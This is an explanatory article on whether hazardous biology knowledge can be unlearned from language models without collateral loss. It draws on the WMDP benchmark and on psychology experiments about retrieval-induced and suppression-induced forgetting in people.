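# Can hazardous knowledge be removed from a language model without damaging related science?

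## What it means to remove hazardous knowledge from a language model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or behaviour. Early work addressed a privacy problem. European law gives people a right to demand that their personal data be erased, but a company that deletes the data may still be running a model that learned from it. Researchers have since tried the harder task of removing knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon while leaving the related biology intact.

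Hazardous knowledge is often dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate science and deliberate harm. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a research post by the AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of virology, which can help a researcher create a vaccine or an attacker design a pathogen. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

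The goal is a model that can explain immunology to a medical student but can't help an attacker use biology to cause harm. Removing all biology would prevent that help, but hardly anyone wants a model without biology. Whether a developer can remove only the hazardous knowledge depends a good deal on how a language model stores what it knows.

### Where a language model keeps its knowledge

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It contains a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected units called neurons. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a modern model has billions of weights. Facts get into the weights through training rather than being written in by hand.

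During training the model predicts the next token of a real passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows. The loss is a number for how bad the prediction was, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient is a list with one entry for each weight: how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The program then moves every weight a small step the other way,

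new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient),

and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used 550 billion tokens for research models of a modest 6.9 billion weights. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, continued afterwards on a smaller and more deliberate selection of text. The most obvious way to unlearn something is to run it backwards. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, describe this method, gradient ascent, as reversing the direction of the gradient so that the loss on the unwanted text goes up.

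Training does not sort a language model's weights by subject, so it can adjust the same weights when the model learns from a passage about vaccine design and from one about a weapons programme.

The sharing also shows up in the model's internal representations, which are the lists of numbers each layer produces as it processes text. Many researchers think of a concept as a direction in the space of these lists. If all the directions had to be at right angles, a layer of N neurons could hold only N separate concepts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a model might represent far more concepts than it has neurons by letting directions overlap, which is called superposition, but cautions that this theory may turn out to be wrong. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) adds that a network has to overlap facts once they outnumber the dimensions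 available for them. If this theory is right, changing one direction will tend to disturb others.

It is less clear how thoroughly models mix their facts. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports individual neurons that each seem to correspond to one entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing such a neuron erased recall of its entity and left recall of others intact, although the effect varied across model families. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that the same fact relies on different weights in different tasks, which suggests that knowledge is more scattered. Neither result settles the question for virology, which is a larger target than a named entity because it comprises thousands of facts that share vocabulary and mechanisms. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that deleting information from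 a model is unlike deleting data from a database, because there is no clean way to find and remove one contained piece.

### Four things people call removal

People use "removal" for at least four different outcomes, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

One approach is refusal training, in which a developer fine-tunes the model on questions about the unwanted subject, paired with replies that decline to answer. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) counts this among the mainstream unlearning methods, but Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, distinguish it from unlearning because it leaves the underlying capability intact. Companies often add classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic acknowledges that neither safeguard changes the knowledge stored in the model,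 and that a determined attacker may still get past both. Refusal can harm science when the model turns away a legitimate virologist, even though it still has the knowledge to answer.

Suppression goes a step further by lowering the probability that the model gives to text about the subject. The model may still contain information it no longer produces, so its failure to answer is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) treats this mathematically by splitting a model into a backbone, the layers that build the internal representation, and a decoder, which turns the representation into words. If the decoder becomes insensitive to a secret, the amount of information about it in the model's output can fall close to zero. The amount in the internal representation, however, has a lower limit that is above zero and depends only on the backbone.

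Deleting knowledge from a model would mean that neither its outputs nor its internal representations still contain it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks unlearning methods by how deep they go. It places most gradient-based methods at the shallowest level, behavioural suppression, and calls true forgetting an open challenge. The Center for AI Safety had earlier claimed, in its announcement *The WMDP Benchmark*, that unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". But in the technical paper of the same name, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that their own method, RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

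The remaining option is to keep the model from learning the material by removing the relevant documents from the training data and training from scratch, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Researchers often call retraining without the data the "gold standard" of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues keep the quotation marks because retraining is very expensive and because models generalise beyond what they have read, so a retrained model may still produce something resembling the removed documents. Anthropic has also tried an intermediate approach, training a model so that its knowledge of virology collects in a part that the developer can later delete.

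"Unlearning" usually means changing a trained model's weights so that it no longer shows the knowledge. The term covers both suppressing the knowledge and deleting it, and it is probably best to keep it that broad until someone has examined the model's internals.

### What to forget, what to keep, and the space between

An unlearning method uses a forget set, which contains examples of the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which contains examples of the knowledge to keep. Barez and colleagues define the goal as a system that no longer exhibits or retains what the forget corpus demonstrates, but performs the same as before on tasks "unrelated to the forget corpus." Taken literally, that definition protects knowledge of French history and arithmetic but not of general virology or immunology, which are harmless yet related to hazardous biology. These fields are examples of adjacent knowledge,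 which is benign knowledge close in subject to the forget set. Collateral loss is the damage unlearning does to adjacent knowledge.

The usual tests have the same gap. Researchers mostly check that a model has kept its general knowledge with MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, law and virology. If every subject counted equally, a model whose virology score fell from 100% to the 25% expected from guessing would lose about 1.3 points from its overall average, which a reader could easily mistake for noise.

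Looking at the virology questions separately helps only somewhat, because many of them are flawed. When Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked 100 of them for *Are We Done with MMLU?*, they found errors in 57, most often a wrong answer in the key. Ten leading models of the time scored between 55% and 60% on the whole sample, but between 86% and 93% on the questions without errors. The flawed questions therefore give a model that knows virology well a misleadingly low starting score, and make a serious loss of knowledge look smaller than it is. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their test of benign biology altogether because it overlapped too much with the hazardous material. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means their test doesn't measure whether a model keeps its knowledge of the subject most at risk.

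Rinberg and colleagues argue that most of the collateral damage affects concepts between the forget set and the retain set, which benchmarks seldom test. They propose measuring this damage as a curve that shows, for each distance from the target concept, the average drop in accuracy from the original model to the altered one across all concepts at that distance. A precise removal method would give a curve that starts high and falls quickly.

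They also distinguish two reasons why the curve might not drop quickly. Some of the spread is incidental, as when a method suppresses two ideas only because they tend to appear together in the training text. Some is unavoidable, because a model could rebuild the hazardous knowledge from benign fragments, so removing it fully would mean removing the fragments too. Better engineering could in principle fix only the incidental spread. The main dispute is over how much of the observed loss is of each kind.

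### WMDP-Bio, a test made of neighbours

Most of the evidence on biology relies on one benchmark, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 four-choice questions written by academics and technical consultants. The questions fall into six categories: the history of bioweapons and bioterrorism, dual-use virology, reverse genetics (reconstructing viruses), research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, viral vectors, and "expanding access" (what might make pathogens easier to obtain).

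Li and colleagues sorted biology into three levels of hazard and drew their test questions from the middle one, because publishing a test of actual weapons knowledge would have helped attackers. The lowest level is general biology, which a model should keep. The middle level is expert-level material such as reverse genetics, and the highest is directly dangerous information. Each question concerns a precursor, a neighbour or a component of something hazardous. They planned to reduce a model's knowledge of the highest level by removing the middle level, while keeping as much of the lowest as possible.

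To screen the questions, the authors dropped any that a domain expert flagged as sensitive, had two more experts judge each biology question, and checked the whole set against US export controls with outside counsel. Apart from historical material, they wrote no questions about how an attacker might release a potential pandemic agent. They withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive and later used them as a private check on the public ones. Both before and after unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private set as on the public one. The authors took this as a sign that WMDP-Bio is a reasonable proxy for the more hazardous knowledge. The match is decent evidence that unlearning reduces both kinds of knowledge together, but no evidence that it is precise, since a method that removed all knowledge of virology would produce the same match.

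A low score on WMDP-Bio therefore partly reflects a loss of benign knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues describe the content as related to biological threats "yet harmless", and some of it is useful to medicine. Li and colleagues acknowledge this usefulness for viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells in gene therapy. They included the subject in the benchmark anyway, judging that wide public access to it would bring little value and might do harm. They tried to favour offensive knowledge over defensive, and they argue that some of it, such as the history of weapons programmes, could be removed without much harm to countermeasures or general biology. That seems plausible for the history, but much less so for viral vectors.

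Both high and low scores need careful interpretation. High scores are now routine, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 78% to 86% for four open models. Li and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't make a model dangerous, because the model may lack the reasoning to combine its knowledge into the steps of an attack. Random guessing gives 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gives 46%. They removed every question that three other models could get right from the options alone, which left 868. A model that had no knowledge of virology but was otherwise good at tests might well score above 25% on the full set. If unlearning lowers a model's score to 25%, the model may have lost more than facts, perhaps including some of its ability to handle questions on the subject at all.

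### Why human forgetting bears on the question

In people, practising recall of some items in a group can also make it harder to recall related items they didn't practise. Psychologists have debated the reason for decades. The inhibition account holds that the unpractised memory has weakened and is harder to recall with any cue, while the interference account holds that it is intact but blocked by a stronger memory under that particular cue. Similarly, when a model stops answering virology questions, the knowledge may be gone or only inaccessible. Brains and neural networks differ too much for results about one to prove anything about the other. But memory researchers have designed experiments to distinguish weakened memories from blocked ones, for instance by trying a new cue, and have found that the same pattern of loss can have several causes.

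## How recalling or suppressing one memory affects related memories

Psychologists use two main experiments to study how people's own mental effort can make them forget. One measures how much recalling some items harms memory for related ones. In the other, people try to keep a particular word out of mind and later remember that word less well. Both effects are modest and appear in most studies, but not all. The closest match to collateral loss in a language model would be an experiment in which people suppress one memory and researchers then test related ones, but there is much less evidence of that kind.

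### The retrieval-practice experiment

Most research on the first effect follows a design that *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting* (Anderson, Bjork and Bjork, 1994) introduced. Participants first study pairs of a category and one of its members, such as fruit–orange, fruit–lemon, drink–rum and drink–vodka. The original study used 48 pairs, six for each of eight categories.

The participant then practises half the words in half the categories, usually three times each, by completing cues such as "fruit: or___" from memory. This gives 12 practised words (orange), 12 unpractised words from the same categories (lemon), and a baseline of 24 words from categories the participant never practised (rum and vodka).

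After a distracting task, often about 20 minutes long, the participant sees each category name in turn and has 30 seconds to write down every word they remember from that category.

People recall the practised words best. They have studied lemon and rum once each and practised neither, and the same amount of time has passed for both. Researchers also rotate the categories, so that those practised by some people serve as the baseline for others. If people still recall lemon less often than rum, practising orange is the likely cause. Psychologists call this gap retrieval-induced forgetting.

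Goodmon and Anderson (2011), in *Semantic integration as a boundary condition on inhibitory processes in episodic retrieval*, provide a clear example. Their participants recalled 81% of practised words, 68% of baseline words and 55% of the unpractised relatives:

benefit of practice = 81 − 68 = 13 points

cost to relatives = 68 − 55 = 13 points

The baseline is needed to tell how much of the 26-point gap between practised and unpractised words is improvement and how much is damage. The damage here is about a fifth of what people would normally have recalled.

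Researchers have reported the effect for pictures, arithmetic facts, conversations and people's memories of their own lives, as well as for word lists. In *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, Nair and Reddy (2026) describe experiments on eyewitness memory in which practising some details of a crime impaired recall of others. They point out that a witness questioned repeatedly about a suspect's appearance may later remember less about the surroundings.

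### How large the loss is, and when it appears

A 13-point drop in recall is larger than usual. Murayama, Miyatsu and colleagues (2014), in *Forgetting as a Consequence of Retrieval*, pooled 512 samples from 143 papers and found an average drop of about 9 points. The standardised effect, which is the difference in recall divided by how much scores vary, was 0.35. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

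Part of the loss arises during the final test. Someone who sees only the word "fruit" tends to write down orange first, and recalling orange makes it harder to come up with lemon. Researchers can prevent this by testing lemon before orange, or by giving a separate letter cue for each word. The measured loss averaged 11 points in studies that let participants choose the order, about twice the 5 points in studies that controlled it.

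The choice of baseline can make the damage look smaller. Most studies compare the same person's recall of two sets of words. A few use a separate group of people who did no practice, and the effect in these studies was larger (0.51 compared with 0.34), although the difference was only marginally significant. Murayama and colleagues suggest that practice may slightly impair recall of even the supposedly unrelated words. Unlearning research could likewise underestimate damage if the subject area used as a control has also lost a little.

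Practising recall of some words causes the most forgetting among words that compete strongly with them. Across twelve samples, the standardised loss was 0.51 for common members of a category, such as banana, and 0.18 for rarer ones, such as guava. In the samples that controlled the order of recall, the loss was 0.49 for common words and zero for rare ones, though the estimate for rare words had a wide margin of error. A word is apparently at risk if it tends to come to mind while the person is looking for a different one, and not merely because the two belong to the same category.

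Trying to recall a word can make people forget related words even when the attempt fails. In 11 samples, participants tried to complete cues such as "fruit: wo___", which no fruit fits, and still forgot some of the fruits they had studied (0.28). Rereading pairs did not reliably make people forget related ones (0.07 in 17 samples), even though in at least one experiment it strengthened the reread words about as much as recall did. Both results matter in the dispute over what causes the forgetting.

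The loss can cross from one category to another. In an experiment by Anderson and Spellman (1995), participants studied blood and tomato under "red", and radish and cracker under "food". Practising red–blood made radish harder to recall when participants were tested on foods, apparently because radishes are also red. Murayama and colleagues found an average loss of 0.20 across 36 samples with similar designs.

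*Interactive Influence of Item Competitive Strength and Inhibition Ability on Retrieval-Induced Forgetting* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the effect of competition depends on the person. The researchers first gave 65 people the Stroop task, which involves responding to the ink colour of a word while ignoring the colour it spells out. They kept the 18 people whom the words slowed down least and the 18 whom they slowed down most. Both groups then did retrieval practice on material that came to mind very readily (occupations and sports), less readily (flowers and fruit) or least readily (diseases and landforms). In the final test, participants saw a mixture of old and new words and had to say which ones they had studied.

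With the weakest competitors, neither group showed reliable forgetting. With medium competitors, both groups recognised about 9 points fewer of the related words than of the baseline words. With the strongest, the less distractible group recognised about 12 points fewer, while the more distractible group showed no drop. Chu and colleagues conclude that people forget a strong competitor only if their inhibition is good enough to suppress it.

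The finding for weak competitors agrees with earlier work, but the difference between the two groups needs more evidence. At high strength it did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.066), and each person's baseline at each strength was only eight words. Competitive strength also varied with subject matter, so some other difference between occupations and landforms could have produced the pattern.

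When samples that used prose passages are excluded from Murayama and colleagues' data, the forgetting was about as strong after a day or more as on the same day. The loss at the later test was 0.40. Nearly half of the samples tested that late used prose, which often behaves differently from word lists, and with those samples included the loss was only 0.09. Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2012) found that the forgetting could last as long as a week.

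Storm and colleagues also found that the loss disappeared when participants saw the unpractised words again from time to time during the practice phase. Developers do something similar when they train a model on a retain set while making it unlearn the forget set, although rereading a word and adjusting a network's weights may have little in common.

Rowland, Bates and DeLosh (2014) replicated the basic effect in *On the reliability of retrieval-induced forgetting*, following the original procedure closely but with more participants. Their 72 students recalled 41% of the related words and 45% of the baseline words. In a shorter online version, 140 people recalled 42% and 50%. Participants in both versions could recall the words in any order, so part of the difference may have arisen during the test.

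In their third experiment, with 67 students, Rowland and colleagues found neither forgetting across categories nor the ordinary forgetting of related words. The students recalled slightly more of the related words than of the baseline words. Rowland and colleagues consider this failure uninformative because their margin of error included both zero and a small real effect. They also list earlier studies in which the forgetting vanished after fairly minor changes, such as hurrying people's answers or putting them under stress, and they note that failed replications rarely get published. The effect is probably real, but it's small and sensitive enough that an experiment with a few dozen people could easily miss it.

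### When related memories are spared or helped

Practicing recall of one memory sometimes leaves related memories unharmed. This seems to depend mainly on whether the person has connected the items to one another, which psychologists call integration. Anderson and McCulloch (1999) showed that forgetting can disappear if participants deliberately relate the words to each other while studying them.

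Goodmon and Anderson found that existing links between words also protect against forgetting, even if participants don't use the links on purpose. In four experiments, forgetting was robust when the practised and unpractised words had few associations with each other, but vanished when they had many.

Prose gives a cleaner comparison because researchers can change how well integrated a text is, for example by shuffling its sentences, without changing the facts in it. Murayama and colleagues compared seven samples in which people read well-integrated text with seven samples in which the text was less integrated. The standardised loss was 0.01 for well-integrated text and 0.25 for less integrated text.

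Recalling one fact can even improve memory for another, an effect psychologists call retrieval-induced facilitation. Rowland and colleagues describe a 2006 study in which Chan, McDermott and Roediger had people read a passage about toucans. Some participants then answered a set of questions about it, while others only reread those questions with their answers. On a later test, the people who had answered the questions did better on a second set that was new to both groups. According to Oliva and Storm (2022), in *Examining the effect size and duration of retrieval-induced facilitation*, Chan later proposed that whether recall helps or harms depends on how well people integrate the material when they learn it and how long they wait before the final test. With well-integrated material and a delay, Chan found a benefit of 9% to 11%, about as large as the average impairment in the word-list experiments.

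Rowland and colleagues conclude that the loss tends to be greatest for moderately related items. Weakly related items hardly compete, so practice doesn't affect them, and very similar items may also be unaffected. A curve for people like the one Rinberg and colleagues proposed for language models might start low, rise and then fall as the distance from the practised item grew.

A biology course is more like the toucan passage than a list of fruits, because a student learns how viruses, cells and antibodies affect one another. But these experiments don't give good reason to expect that immunology would be fairly safe when a developer removes some virology, because the participants were all trying to strengthen a memory. Links between facts may help when recalling one brings others to mind, but trying to weaken a fact could also damage the facts linked to it.

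### Suppressing a memory on purpose

Anderson and Green introduced the second main experiment, the Think/No-Think task, in 2001. In *Tracking the intrusion of unwanted memories into awareness with event-related potentials*, Hellerstedt, Johansson and Anderson (2016) used a typical version of the task and also recorded brain activity. Their participants learned pairs of unrelated Swedish words, practising until they could recall the right-hand word from the left-hand one in more than two-thirds of the pairs.

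In the next phase, the left-hand words appeared alone. If a word was green, the participant had to think of its partner and keep it in mind. If it was red, the participant had to read it and pay full attention to it while keeping the partner from coming to mind. Each word appeared eight times. The researchers left some pairs out of this phase to serve as a baseline.

The final test was a surprise because the researchers had told everyone the study was about attention. Participants saw the left-hand words again and tried to recall every partner, including the ones they had been avoiding. The researchers counted only pairs that a participant had definitely learned beforehand. The 32 participants recalled 95% of the baseline words, 94.5% of the words they had kept thinking about and 89.7% of the words they had suppressed. The 5.3-percentage-point difference between baseline and suppressed words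 is called suppression-induced forgetting.

The unwanted words often came to mind anyway at first, but less often as the task went on. People whose intrusions declined fastest tended to forget more, although the correlation was moderate (0.40).

As with retrieval practice, the choice of comparison matters. Nair, Eyer and Faust (2020), in *Neurophysiologic evidence for increased retrieval suppression among negative ruminators*, explain that the most reliable result is the difference in recall between words people thought about and words they suppressed. But some of that difference can arise because thinking about the first group improved recall of those words. Only recall below the baseline shows that suppression impaired memory, and that effect is smaller and doesn't always appear.

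Retrieval practice and the Think/No-Think task are easy to confuse because in both, people forget something as a result of controlling what comes to mind. In retrieval practice, someone trying to remember "orange" forgets "lemon" as a side effect, which is relevant to whether unlearning causes collateral loss. In the Think/No-Think task, someone trying to avoid thinking of a word forgets that word, which is relevant to whether an attempt at removal affects its target.

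*Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression* (Clark, Todorovic and colleagues, 2025) combined 500 effects from 120 studies of suppression-induced forgetting. The average loss was about 6 points when the test used the original cue, 5 to 6 points when it used a new one, and 2 to 4 points when people only had to recognise the item. The loss was larger for memories of people's own lives than for words or images, and in tests with the original cue it grew with the number of suppression attempts. Results varied widely between studies. Michael Anderson, who co-invented the suppression task, is a co-author, so the analysis isn't a fully independent check.

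Some experiments have found no forgetting. The 2025 review *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* lists null results from several teams, including those of Bulevich, Meier and Wessel. It also cites an earlier meta-analysis that found a small to moderate effect in healthy people but no significant effect across samples with psychological disorders or symptoms.

One possible reason for the failures is that researchers can't see whether participants are suppressing anything. Someone who expects a test might quietly rehearse the red words instead. In Liu, Hulbert and colleagues' *Task compliance predicts suppression-induced forgetting in a large sample* (2021), participants who followed the instructions more closely tended to forget more. Poor compliance may therefore explain some of the null results, but this kind of explanation also makes the effect harder to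 disprove.

Some people suppress a memory by pushing it away directly, while others recall something else instead. In *Neural mechanisms of motivated forgetting*, Anderson and Hanslmayr (2014) report that the two strategies produced similar amounts of forgetting but involved different brain activity. Clark and colleagues found that thinking of a substitute increased forgetting when the test used the original cue but reduced it when the test used a new one. Recalling a substitute gives the old cue a new, competing answer, so this form of suppression partly resembles retrieval practice.

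It is less clear how long the forgetting lasts. Anderson and Hanslmayr cite one study in which it lasted at least 24 hours and other evidence that it may be gone after a week.

### Whether suppression reaches related memories

Neither experiment, in its usual form, tests whether suppressing one memory harms related ones. Think/No-Think studies often use pairs of unrelated words, as Hellerstedt and colleagues did, and then test only those words. A participant could therefore lose a good deal of related knowledge without the experimenters noticing.

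Researchers have tried many other tests, but these mostly measure recall of the suppressed item itself. Anderson and Hanslmayr give the example of someone who learns the pair ordeal–roach and then suppresses "roach" whenever "ordeal" appears. That person will later find "roach" harder to recall, even when given a new cue, "insect". This test doesn't measure whether the person has also become worse at recalling related words such as "beetle".

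*The impact of retrieval suppression on conceptual implicit memory* (Taubenfeld, Anderson and Levy, 2018) came closer to testing knowledge of a subject. Participants suppressed words from categories such as vegetables and occupations, and later judged as quickly as possible whether each word belonged to a given category. But this task again measures access to the suppressed word, not whether other vegetables have become harder to remember.

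People can lose details of a complex memory they suppress, even when they still know what it was about. In *Direct Suppression as a Mechanism for Controlling Unpleasant Memories in Daily Life*, participants could still identify 93% of the scenes they had suppressed, compared with 99% of the baseline scenes. They also recalled fewer details, about 9.8 on average compared with 11.1. These details were part of the scenes they were trying not to picture, so the loss was damage to the target memories, not to related ones.

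Lying about parts of an event may also impair memory of it. Nair and Reddy describe a virtual-reality study in which people watched a plane crash and then falsely denied having seen certain details. A week later, they remembered the scene less well. One proposed explanation is that inhibition spreads from the denied details to others associated with them. Nair and Reddy caution that the behavioural evidence doesn't establish inhibition as the cause, and lying about a memory also involves more than keeping it out of mind.

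This is weak evidence for either conclusion, that deliberate suppression spreads to related memories or that it affects only its target. To test this directly, researchers could have people learn "roach" and "beetle" with different cues and suppress only "roach", then compare their recall of "beetle" with their recall of an unrelated word they had learned equally well.

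## Inhibition, interference and other explanations of the loss

Someone who practises recalling "orange" and then forgets "lemon" may have a weaker memory of lemon. Or the memory may be as strong as before, but orange keeps coming to mind first. The person may also be thinking back to the practice phase, where lemon never appeared. All three explanations fit the basic experiment, so psychologists have spent some thirty years looking for variations that would distinguish them. The distinction matters in practice because it affects whether the person could still get lemon back.

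### How each account works

On the inhibition account, the damage happens during practice. The cue "fruit: or___" brings several fruits to mind, and the person has to suppress lemon and banana to recall orange. The suppression lasts, so lemon is still harder to recall at the test. In 2003 Michael Anderson, who has done most to develop this account, listed four properties that would distinguish it from its rivals. People should forget related words only if they have been trying to recall something. The words that compete most strongly with the practised word should be forgotten most. The amount of forgetting shouldn't depend on how much stronger the practised word has become. The forgotten word should be harder to recall with any cue, because the memory itself is weaker.

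On the interference account, the damage happens at the test. Recall depends on how strong a memory is relative to everything else under the same cue. The simplest version is a ratio rule:

P(item) = strength of the item ÷ summed strength of all items under the cue

Suppose orange, lemon and banana are each linked to the cue "fruit" with a strength of 1, and each one's chance of coming to mind is its share of the total strength. Each then has a 1/3 chance. If practice raises orange's strength to 3, the total becomes 5. Orange now has a 3/5 chance, and lemon and banana drop to 1/5 each, although their own strengths haven't changed.

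*On testing the strength independence assumption in retrieval-induced forgetting* (Raaijmakers, 2016) uses a fuller version called SAM (Search of Associative Memory). In each attempt at recall, the person first lands on a memory and then tries to reconstruct the word from it. The chance of landing on a memory depends on its relative strength, and the chance of reconstructing the word depends on the memory's absolute strength. If the attempt fails, the person tries again, up to some limit. Practising orange makes the search less likely to land on lemon but doesn't affect the reconstruction. If a person had five independent tries and always reconstructed the word after landing on lemon, they would recall it 87% of the time before practice (1 − (2/3)⁵) and 67% of the time after (1 − (4/5)⁵).

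Giving people the first letters of "lemon" helps them but doesn't remove the interference. In Raaijmakers's simulations, the letters halve the strength of every word they don't fit. Lemon's chance on a single try is then 1/2 before practice (1 out of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) and 1/3 after it (1 out of 1 + 1.5 + 0.5). Many experiments use letter cues to control the order of recall, and a loss in them could still come from interference.

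*An associative learning account for retrieval-induced forgetting*, by Hiatt and Jones, describes a variant in which strengthening the link from "fruit" to "orange" actively weakens the links from "fruit" to other words. In this account, the links from that cue weaken, but the memories of the other words do not.

Jonker, Seli and MacLeod (2013), in *Putting Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Context*, propose that the loss occurs because people think back to the wrong context. Context means the surroundings, mood and train of thought that a person had while learning something, and recall is easier when the same context is in mind again. They argue that switching from reading word pairs to searching memory changes a person's mental context. At the test, "fruit" reminds people of the practice phase, which is more recent and included orange but not lemon. "Drink" can only remind them of the study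 phase, because they practised no drinks. People therefore have the right context in mind when they try to recall rum, but not when they try to recall lemon. On this account, the loss appears only if the context changes between study and practice and the person returns to the practice context at the test.

### Trying a new cue

If practice only strengthens a rival under one cue, people should still be able to recall the forgotten word from a different cue. Anderson and Spellman (1995), in *On the Status of Inhibitory Mechanisms in Cognition*, tested this with the experiment in which practising red–blood made people forget radish, a word they had studied under "food". The ratio rule can't explain that result, because blood isn't one of the foods, so practising it changes neither the strength of radish under "food" nor the total that radish competes with. On the inhibition account, "red" brings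 radish to mind during practice because radishes are red, and the person suppresses it. Anderson and Spellman concluded that classical interference theories were insufficient.

Psychologists call a cue like "food" in this experiment an independent cue, because practice hasn't strengthened a competing answer to it. Hulbert and Anderson (2020), in *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?*, used such cues in an older kind of experiment. Participants learned pairs such as moss–north, then learned a new partner for the same cue, as in moss–damp. They recalled the new partner up to 12 times. In the final test they tried to recall "north", either from "moss" or from the first letters of "north" and a new word related to it. Recalling the new partner impaired memory for the old one even when the test used the new cue.

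The same thing seems to happen with memories of people's own lives. *Repeated Retrieval of Generalized Memories can Impair Specific Autobiographical Recall* (Matsumoto, Mochizuki and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 30 students thought of a specific event for each of 20 cue words. For half of the cues, they then repeatedly recalled a general memory, such as often walking in a local park. They later remembered 77% of the specific events that shared a cue with a general memory and 89% of the others. A second experiment with 30 students found a loss under new cues as well. Matsumoto and colleagues point out that this matters outside the laboratory because everyday life supplies many reminders. A memory blocked under one reminder will probably come back under another, while a weakened memory may not.

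In *Reconsidering unconscious persistence*, Wang, Luppi and colleagues (2019) applied the same reasoning to deliberate suppression. Their participants learned pairs such as nylon–tape and kept the second word of some pairs out of mind. Then, in what they believed was a separate creativity study, they solved puzzles such as finding one word that goes with "measure", "worm" and "video" (tape). They found suppressed words less often than words they had learned but not suppressed. The puzzles never mentioned "nylon", so a blocked link between nylon and tape can't easily explain the result.

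Other experiments have found no loss with new cues, including the inconclusive replication by Rowland and colleagues and four more listed by Jonker and colleagues. In one of Jonker and colleagues' own earlier experiments, people studied body parts without being told that some were organs and others joints, then practised recalling words of one kind. When the test cue named the other kind, they no longer showed any forgetting. Forgetting returned when people had practised words of both kinds. Jonker and colleagues explain this by context, but the result also follows from the ratio rule, since a cue such as "joints" leaves the strengthened organs out of the total. If the memories themselves had been lastingly weakened, the forgetting should still have appeared with the new cue.

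Critics have also questioned whether independent cues are independent. A person who sees "food: ra___" might silently think of the colour red, which would bring the strengthened rival back to mind. Noreen and MacLeod (2015), in *What Do We Really Know about Cognitive Inhibition?*, describe a reply in which Huddleston and Anderson found that such effects arise only when researchers haven't properly controlled how the words relate to each other. Noreen and MacLeod add that it is hard to know when the control is good enough.

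Even a real loss under every cue might not require inhibition. Huber, a memory researcher at the University of Massachusetts, has proposed an extension of SAM in which interference also occurs at the reconstruction step, after the search has reached the right memory. If people have learned to produce a different response at that step, the memory could be hard to recall whichever cue is used.

Recognition tests show people the word itself, so they don't have to search for a cue. Researchers have sometimes found forgetting on these tests too, though Jonker and colleagues report that several of their own attempts failed to find it. They also cite work by Verde and Perfect, who found forgetting when people took their time over each answer but not when they had to answer quickly. This fits the context account, because hurried people have less chance to think back to the original context, but Jonker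 and colleagues admit that explaining mixed results this way is somewhat circular.

Experiments with independent cues still provide the best evidence for inhibition, as Jonker and colleagues agree. The pooled loss that Murayama and colleagues found in these experiments is hard to dismiss as chance, but it was little more than half the usual size. It is reasonable to suspect that inhibition causes part of the ordinary loss and interference or context causes the rest.

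### Practice without recall

If people forget "lemon" because they had to suppress it, merely rereading fruit–orange should not make them forget it. The pooled studies mostly support this prediction. In Hulbert and Anderson's second experiment, half of the participants saw moss–damp repeatedly without having to recall "damp", and they showed no loss of "north" under the new cue.

Anderson, Bjork and Bjork compared two kinds of practice in 2000. One group completed the usual cues, such as "fruit: pe___". Another saw the fruit and had to recall the category, as in "fr___: peach", which shouldn't make peach compete with other fruits. Both kinds improved recall of peach by the same amount, but only the usual kind made people forget related words. Anderson and his colleagues took this as evidence that competition, not the strengthening of the practised word, causes the loss.

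Raaijmakers and Jakab (2011), in *Retrieval-induced forgetting without competition*, suspected that the second task had been too easy to strengthen the link much. They had 36 students learn items grouped by a property, such as round–button, and then practise recalling the property from the item. The students were given no first letters and saw the right answer after each attempt. They later recalled 64% of the practised items, 44% of the baseline items and 38% of the unpractised relatives. Recall of the relatives was therefore 6 points below baseline, although in theory the practice involved no competition between items. A person who has just produced "round" might still think of other round things. The students also had to type the item itself, which the researchers recognise as a possible objection. A second experiment again found forgetting.

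Other kinds of practice can have the same effect. Jonker and MacLeod showed people the word "dog" and asked for a type of dog, such as beagle. They didn't have to recall "dog", so cats and horses shouldn't have competed with it, yet people forgot the other pets they had studied. *Retrieval-induced forgetting in recall* (2013) reports that practice without retrieval causes forgetting when the task emphasises context or when a cue has more competitors. A version of the SAM memory model had predicted both results.

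Jonker and colleagues then made rereading cause forgetting by changing the context. In their first experiment, 30 students studied 48 word pairs, reread some of them, and showed no forgetting of related words. A second group did the same but spent a minute between studying and rereading imagining their parents' house and sketching its layout, and this group did forget. In a replication, students who did the house task recalled 54% of the related words and 63% of the baseline words.

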